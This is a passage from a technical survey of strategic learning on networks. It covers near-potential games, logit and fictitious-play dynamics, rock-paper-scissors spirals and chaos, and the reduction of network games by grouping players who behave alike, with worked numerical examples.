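In simulations, 100 players were all linked to one another, with weights within a millionth of 1 or −1, which made α about 0.00008. Across 100 such networks, players who ignored gains of up to 2α always settled, while players who responded to every gain settled within 10,000 steps in only 89. The paper also gives a method in which all players adjust at once in small steps. It reaches profiles where nobody can gain more than 2α, provided that each player's payoff is concave in that player's own choice.

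Rokade and colleagues list several families of random networks on which α vanishes as the population grows, but these results are weaker than they look. In the sparse random networks, each possible link exists with probability at most 1/Nʳ, where N is the number of players and r is above 2. There are about N² possible links, so a large network of this kind almost certainly has none. The small-world networks and stars in the list almost certainly keep their original symmetric form. A one-way link of weight 1 adds 1 to the total for both of its players, which is as much as it can ever add to a payoff. The method is therefore suited to networks where links run both ways with slightly different strengths.

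Two papers extend the approach to players who control a system that changes over time. According to *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026), α again depends on the asymmetry between pairs of players, and the part due to asymmetry can vanish as the population grows on suitably structured networks. *Distributed Learning of α-Potential Functions in Strategic Multi-agent Systems* (2026) replaces the formula for the potential with a numerical search. For three players, the search found a function that fitted the players' gains better than the formula did. For 50 players on a ring, even a quadratic potential has 1,325 coefficients, too many for the global search, so the paper uses a local method.

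### Weights can shorten the distance

Multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive weight leaves best responses unchanged, so we can also look for the nearest potential game after this rescaling. Candogan and colleagues require weights of at least 1, because otherwise shrinking all payoffs towards zero would make any game seem close to a potential game. For the two hunters who value the stag at 1 and 1.2, suitable weights reduce the distance to zero. Weighting does not help the three hunters on the triangle, whose six gains of 0.1 still add up to at least 0.6.

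Cheng and Ji give an example with three players who have two, two and three strategies. They measure the Euclidean distance between the lists of payoffs, keeping player 1's payoffs fixed. The nearest game with an exact potential is 3.39 away, while the nearest with a weighted potential is only 0.058 away. In that weighted potential game, the players' payoffs change by 1, 0.51 and 2.09 times as much as the potential.

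Under simultaneous best response, the original game and this weighted potential game move to the same next profile from each of the 12 profiles. Cheng and Ji define a near weighted potential game by this identical behaviour, rather than by a small distance between the games. The players may still never settle. In the example, two profiles are equilibria, but from six of the 12 starting profiles the players end up alternating endlessly between two other profiles, as can happen in potential games when everybody revises at once.

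Hu and colleagues use the same rescaling for their self-driving vehicles. When the vehicles respond to each other with unequal strength, scaling each one's objective gives a tighter bound on how much any of them could gain by deviating.

### Logit choice and learning from past play

Rescaling does not carry over to logit choice. For unscaled payoffs, Candogan and colleagues bound the difference between the long-run probability of any profile and its probability under Blume's formula for the nearest potential game. With h profiles and noise level K, the difference is at most α(h − 1)/K. The bound tends to zero as α does, but it is uninformative when the noise is low or the population is large.

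The true difference can be much smaller than the bound. For the three hunters on the triangle at K = 0.5, the bound is 1.4, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Yet the formula is exact here. The population spends 39.3% of its time at each uniform profile and 3.6% at each of the six mixed ones, just as if all the hunters valued the stag at 1.1. Compared with that case, a hunter whose neighbours disagree is more likely to follow the next player and less likely to follow the other by the same amount, and on the triangle these two errors cancel. The cyclic part of the game affects only the direction of movement. A hunter whose neighbours disagree chooses the more profitable strategy 55% of the time, so the population tends to go round the six mixed profiles in one direction.

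Candogan and colleagues obtain a better bound for fictitious play, in which all players revise at once, each best-responding to how often the others have used each strategy so far. After enough rounds, the potential averaged over these frequencies rises whenever some player could gain more than α times the number of players by switching strategy. For the triangle, this threshold is 0.3. If the game has finitely many equilibria and α is small enough, the frequencies end up near one of them, and their distance from it shrinks to zero as α does.

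### Adding cyclic parts on a lattice

In their review, Szabó and Borsos add a cyclic part of increasing strength to games that have a potential, using logit choice throughout. One of these games is a snowdrift game in which two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 0.3 and the defector 1.4. The cyclic part added to it is matching pennies with a stake of 0.1.

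Without the side bet, two linked players at K = 0.3 spend 38.0% of their time in each of the two profiles where one cooperates and the other defects. With the bet, the shares become 39.6% and 34.5%. The bet pushes the players round the four profiles in one direction, and they spend more time in the profile before the hardest step.

On a square lattice, the two roles in the bet alternate like the colours of a chessboard. Without the bet, the snowdrift game has two equally good patterns at low noise, with cooperators on all the black squares or all the white ones. The bet makes one of these patterns more likely, unless the two equilibria of the pair game are equally far above both CC and DD in potential. In that case, the bet only lowers the noise level at which the order breaks down.

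As with the stag hunters' side bet, a large enough stake, here above 0.15, makes an otherwise profitable switch on a single link unprofitable. Szabó and Borsos measure how much more often moves happen in one direction than in the other. As the noise falls to zero, this imbalance disappears when the stake is 0.1 and grows without bound when it is 0.175 or 0.25.

Rock-paper-scissors can be more disruptive. Suppose players on a lattice want to match their neighbours and have three equally good strategies. At low noise, patches of each strategy form and grow until one strategy covers nearly the whole lattice. If we add rock-paper-scissors, each strategy slowly invades the one it beats. The boundaries then curl into rotating spirals around the points where three patches meet, and the patches stop growing. Their typical size is inversely proportional to the rock-paper-scissors stake.

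A large enough lattice therefore never settles on one strategy, however small the stake. This is consistent with Candogan and colleagues' bound for logit choice, because the bound depends on the number of profiles and so allows large effects in large populations. The outcome also depends on whether the strategies are equally good. If the potential favours one of them, that strategy takes over unless the cyclic part is strong enough to keep the spirals going.

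In rock-paper-scissors on its own, under asynchronous logit choice, each strategy occupies a third of the lattice and there is almost no spatial pattern. If all players revise at once, large patches form, and the players in each patch cycle through the strategies in step.

### How much potential is enough

The evidence on games far from both extremes is mainly experimental. In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) split each game into its potential and harmonic parts and divided the size of the potential part by the combined size of both. This ratio is 1 for a game with an exact potential and 0 for matching pennies. They then drew a million random games for each number of players and strategies, and let all the players simultaneously and gradually shift their probabilities towards strategies that earned more.

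Games with a value below 0.4 rarely settled, and games above 0.6 mostly did. The average value fell as the games grew, so large random games tend to be far from having a potential. Network games need not follow this pattern, because their payoffs are not independent random numbers. If the game on every link has an exact potential, the value is 1 for a network of any size.

### Chaos with three strategies

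*Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte, 2020) studies games with no random choice, in which every node keeps a mix of strategies. A strategy's share at a node grows at a rate equal to its payoff against the neighbours' current mixes minus the node's average payoff. This is the replicator equation, a standard model of a single well-mixed population, applied separately at each node.

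With two strategies and the same symmetric game on every link, nothing complicated can happen. Griffin and colleagues show this from the stability of the rest points, but the potential gives a shorter argument. Let xᵢ be the share of C at node i and gᵢ the extra payoff from C there. Then xᵢ changes at the rate xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)gᵢ, and the average potential rises at the rate

sum over all nodes of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)gᵢ².

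This is never negative, so the population cannot cycle.

The shape of the network also limits which nodes can keep mixing. Griffin and colleagues prove that, in coordination and anti-coordination games, two linked nodes cannot both mix at a stable rest point. In the stag hunt, each neighbour of a mixing node must therefore play a single strategy, and exactly 6/11 of the neighbours must play C, so the number of neighbours must be a multiple of 11.

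Rock-paper-scissors behaves very differently. Whatever one node earns on a link, the other loses, so the product of all the strategy shares at all the nodes (nine numbers on a triangle) never changes. If every node starts out using every strategy, no strategy can die out at any node, and the nodes can't settle on the even mix of one third each unless they started there.

On a single link, the motion is regular. On a triangle, Griffin and colleagues found numerically that it stays regular for starting points near the even mix but becomes chaotic further away. There, tiny differences in the starting mixes grow until the paths no longer resemble each other. They found the same on a four-node network.

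## Reducing the network instead: grouping players that behave alike

Requiring a potential restricts the two-player game but leaves the network almost unrestricted. Wang and Wu instead allow any symmetric payoff table with any number of strategies, and look for networks on which groups of players always act alike, so that one player can represent each group. In their model, all players revise their strategies at the same time by best response, and each player's payoff is the weighted average of the payoffs from its links.

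Others had merged players or variables this way before. *Lumping evolutionary game dynamics on networks* (Iacobelli, Madeo and Mocenni, 2016) did it for networks on which differential equations govern the players' strategies. *Reducing Boolean Networks with Backward Boolean Equivalence* (Argyris, Lluch Lafuente and colleagues, 2021) grouped on/off variables that stay equal once they start equal. Wang and Wu give a necessary and sufficient condition for best response.

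### The condition

Divide the players into classes, so that each player belongs to exactly one. The members of every class will play alike forever, whatever the game, if and only if two things hold:

- All members of a class start with the same strategy.
- All members of a class place the same share of their link weight on each class, including their own.

If all links are equally strong, the share is the fraction of a player's neighbours who belong to the class. For example, suppose players 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and players 4, 5 and 6 are linked only to players 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Each inner player has two thirds of its neighbours in the triangle and one third outside it, while each outer player's only neighbour is an inner player. The inner and outer players therefore form two classes, which reduces the number of profiles from 64 to four.

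Suppose the players are in a stag hunt, and the inner players start with C and the outer players with D. Two thirds of each inner player's neighbours play C, which is above the threshold of 6/11, so the inner players stay with C. The outer players switch, and everyone plays C after one round. If the inner players start with D and the outer players with C, everyone plays D after one round.

To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose every class is uniform in some round. A player's average payoff from a strategy is then the sum, over all classes, of the share of the player's weight on that class times the payoff against the class's current strategy. Members of the same class have the same shares, so any given strategy gives them the same payoff, and they choose the same best response (Wang and Wu's players break ties by taking the lowest-numbered strategy). Every class is therefore uniform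 in the next round, and by induction in every later round.

The condition on shares is necessary because any two players who violate it will choose different strategies in some game. Suppose two members of a class place shares of 1/2 and 2/3 on some class. If that class plays C and everyone else plays D, then in the stag hunt the first member responds with D and the second with C. For any other pair of unequal shares, there is a two-strategy game with a threshold between them. A looser grouping may still work for one particular game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, best-responders all defect after one round on any network.

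If all players form a single class, every network meets the condition on shares, because each player places its whole weight on that class. But this partition only describes what happens when all players start alike. Wang and Wu's definition allows it, so their advice to check whether a suitable partition exists should also require that the partition be informative.

### One extra link

Adding a link between players 2 and 4 gives player 2 four neighbours, two inner and two outer. If the inner players start on C and the outer ones on D, player 2 sees only half its neighbours on C and switches to D, while players 1 and 3 stay on C and the outer players all switch to C. In the next round player 2 returns to C, but players 4 and 5 switch to D, and in the round after that all three switch back. These three alternate forever, whereas without the extra link everyone agreed after one round.

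Grouping the players differently does not make the reduction work on the new network, because the condition on shares holds only if all six players form one class or each player is a class of its own.

### Thirty players as five

Wang and Wu's main example has 30 players on a weighted network, with two strategies. Strategy 1 earns 0.8 against itself and 0.5 against strategy 2, which earns 0.6 against strategy 1 and 1 against itself. A player therefore chooses strategy 1 only if at least 5/7 of its link weight, about 71%, is on players using it. The players fall into five classes, and the table gives the share of link weight that each member places on each class:

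| Class (members) | On class 1 | On class 2 | On class 3 | On class 4 | On class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (6) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 0 |
| 2 (5) | 4/19 | 4/19 | 5/19 | 0 | 6/19 |
| 3 (6) | 1/7 | 5/21 | 2/7 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 (6) | 1/17 | 0 | 7/17 | 4/17 | 5/17 |
| 5 (7) | 0 | 6/19 | 0 | 5/19 | 8/19 |

Once the classes are uniform, the 25 fractions contain everything that matters about the network, and the number of profiles falls from about 1.07 billion to 32.

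Grouping n players into M classes cuts the time needed to test whether the players can reach a common strategy by a factor of k³⁽ⁿ⁻ᴹ⁾. Here that factor is 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², which reduces the test from roughly 2⁹⁰ operations to 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The memory required falls by a factor of 2⁵⁴. The time needed to test whether outside control can steer the players between any two profiles falls by a factor of k⁴⁽ⁿ⁻ᴹ⁾.

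The outside control comes from control players, extra neighbours whose strategies a designer sets. In the example, one control player linked to the stand-in for class 2 is enough to bring the five stand-ins to a common strategy within five rounds from any of the 32 profiles. On the full network, five control players replace this one, each linked to a different member of class 2, and all five use the same strategy. Each link's weight is proportional to that member's total link weight, so the members still have equal shares.

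### When members of a class start differently

The 32 profiles make up only one in 33.5 million of the possible starting profiles. To handle the rest, Wang and Wu add a first stage of control, in which the members of each class play only with one another and with a control player linked to one of them, until the class is uniform. In the example, the five classes need 3, 2, 5, 3 and 4 rounds, so the classes begin to play each other after the fifth round, and the reduced model applies from then on.

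This is a way to steer players, and it doesn't predict what they would do if left alone. Members of a class who start with different strategies may never agree. In the four-player network from the beginning, players 2 and 3 form a class because each has two neighbours, player 1 and the other. Yet these two took turns as the lone defector forever. The reduced network has three players and covers eight of the 16 profiles, which don't include the two in this cycle.

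The savings also apply only to the second stage. Checking the first stage with matrices requires a separate model for each class, with up to 2⁷ = 128 profiles in the example. That is trivial here, but in general both the number of classes and the size of the largest class must be small. If matrices can handle at most 30 players, the two stages together can handle at most 30 classes of 30, or 900 players.

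The reduced test of control also checks less than the full one. On the full network, the test would check whether the players can reach every profile, including those in which members of a class differ. Uniform classes under uniform control can never reach those profiles, so the reduced test checks only whether control can steer the players among the uniform ones. In the example it can't, because once all 30 players use strategy 2, the control players can't move them.

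### Turns, imitation and errors

Players in the same class keep playing the same strategy only if they revise together. Suppose players 2 and 3 of the four-player network start on C and the others on D. Under simultaneous best response, the network ends on D, as the reduced model predicts. If player 1 revises first, the network ends on C, which the reduced model fails to predict. The guarantee from a potential, by contrast, requires players to take turns.

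Wang and Wu say their method works for any rule that depends only on a player's direct neighbours. They exclude unconditional imitation, the rule in Nowak and May's lattice model, because a neighbour's payoff depends on that neighbour's own neighbours. Excluding it seems too cautious. If every class is uniform and payoffs are averages, all members of a class earn the same payoff, and two players in one class have neighbours in the same classes. They therefore see the same payoffs and copy the same strategy, provided they break ties by strategy rather than by the neighbour's number. With summed payoffs, the members of a class would also need equal total link weights.

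Random errors are a bigger obstacle, because members of a class make them independently. Three stag hunters on a triangle form a single class, but if one player represents them, each of its errors counts as an error by all three. Under logit choice with summed payoffs at K = 0.1, this single player plays D 88% of the time, while three separate hunters who all revise at once are at all-D 99.7% of the time.

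Players in symmetric positions still share their long-run behaviour. In *Symmetries in the time-averaged dynamics of networks*, Sorrentino, Siddique and Pecora (2017) simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a randomly chosen player becomes a cooperator with a probability that depends on its neighbours' strategies and payoffs. Players who can be swapped by relabelling the network without changing its links cooperated about equally often over time, though not at the same moments. They also simulated reduced networks with one player for each class of interchangeable players. Reducing one network to about a fifth of its size cut computing time by roughly 95%, with an error of about 2% in the cooperation rates.

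*Dimension-reduction of dynamics on real-world networks with symmetry* (Ward, 2021) avoids the approximation by merging profiles instead of players. Two profiles count as one if exchanging symmetric players turns one into the other. In the network of inner and outer players, each inner player and its outer neighbour have four possible combinations of strategies, and it only matters how many of the three pairs have each combination. This merges the 64 profiles into 20. Treating each class as a single player would leave only four, but Ward's reduction is exact from every starting profile, for players who revise one at a time and make errors.

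### How often networks have such classes

Most of the evidence concerns grouping players by symmetry, which guarantees equal shares but is not necessary for them. For example, if one central player is linked to everyone in a ring of three and a ring of four, each of the seven ring players has a third of its neighbours in the centre and two thirds in the rings. Two classes are therefore enough, but grouping by symmetry gives three because it separates the two rings. *Symmetry- and Input-Cluster Synchronization in Networks* (2018) notes that a scalable algorithm exists for finding the smallest number of classes under the related condition that members of a class have equal numbers of links to each class.

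*Exploiting symmetry in network analysis* (Sánchez García, 2018) merged symmetric nodes in 13 real networks with between 1,419 and 5.2 million nodes. The share of nodes that remained ranged from 48% in a network of human diseases to 98% in California's road network. Merging can save a lot of storage, but it leaves too many strategy profiles to enumerate. Even the disease network keeps about 685 classes of nodes, which gives about 2⁶⁸⁵ profiles if each class chooses between two strategies.

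Reduction works better on small networks. Ward examined 1,524 real networks with at most 100 nodes, mostly of chemicals and animal groups, and found some symmetry in more than 80% of them. In 62 networks, there were too many profiles to fit in a typical laptop's memory until they were merged. The reduced versions of 15 large networks were still far too large. Sorrentino and colleagues' examples fall close to the limit of thirty. A karate club with 34 members has 27 symmetry classes, just under the limit, while a telecommunications network with 51 nodes still has 33.

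These counts probably make the method look more effective than it is when links have different strengths. Ward removed the weights from the networks, which can only add symmetry, and Sánchez García remarks that expecting measured weights to match exactly may be unrealistic. Wang and Wu's condition also requires the measured shares to match exactly. Large random networks typically have no symmetry, although Sorrentino and colleagues' 20-node random network had only 14 classes.

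Symmetry is also easily lost, as the extra link between players 2 and 4 showed. *Spectral Characteristics of Network Redundancy* (2009) notes that a network's symmetries are very sensitive to added nodes. One response is to accept classes whose members behave only nearly alike. Ward, Timár and Simon (2025), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Dynamics on Networks*, average the exact model over such classes of profiles to derive the usual equations for average behaviour.

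### Against the potential

On a random network of 10,000 stag hunters, the potential still guarantees that players who take turns settle, but grouping would typically leave far too many classes for a matrix. Rock-paper-scissors has no potential, but on the network of inner and outer players, grouping reduces its 729 profiles to nine. From any of the nine, all six players choose the same strategy within two rounds, then cycle together from rock to paper to scissors forever.

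Grouping doesn't guarantee that players settle, as that cycle shows. With a potential, we can prove convergence without tracing the profiles, whereas the reduced model only makes them few enough to trace. The two methods can also complement each other. On the inner and outer network, we can use the potential to prove that stag hunters who take turns revising settle from any of the 64 profiles. If they all revise at once, we can use the reduced model to trace play from the four profiles in which each class is uniform.
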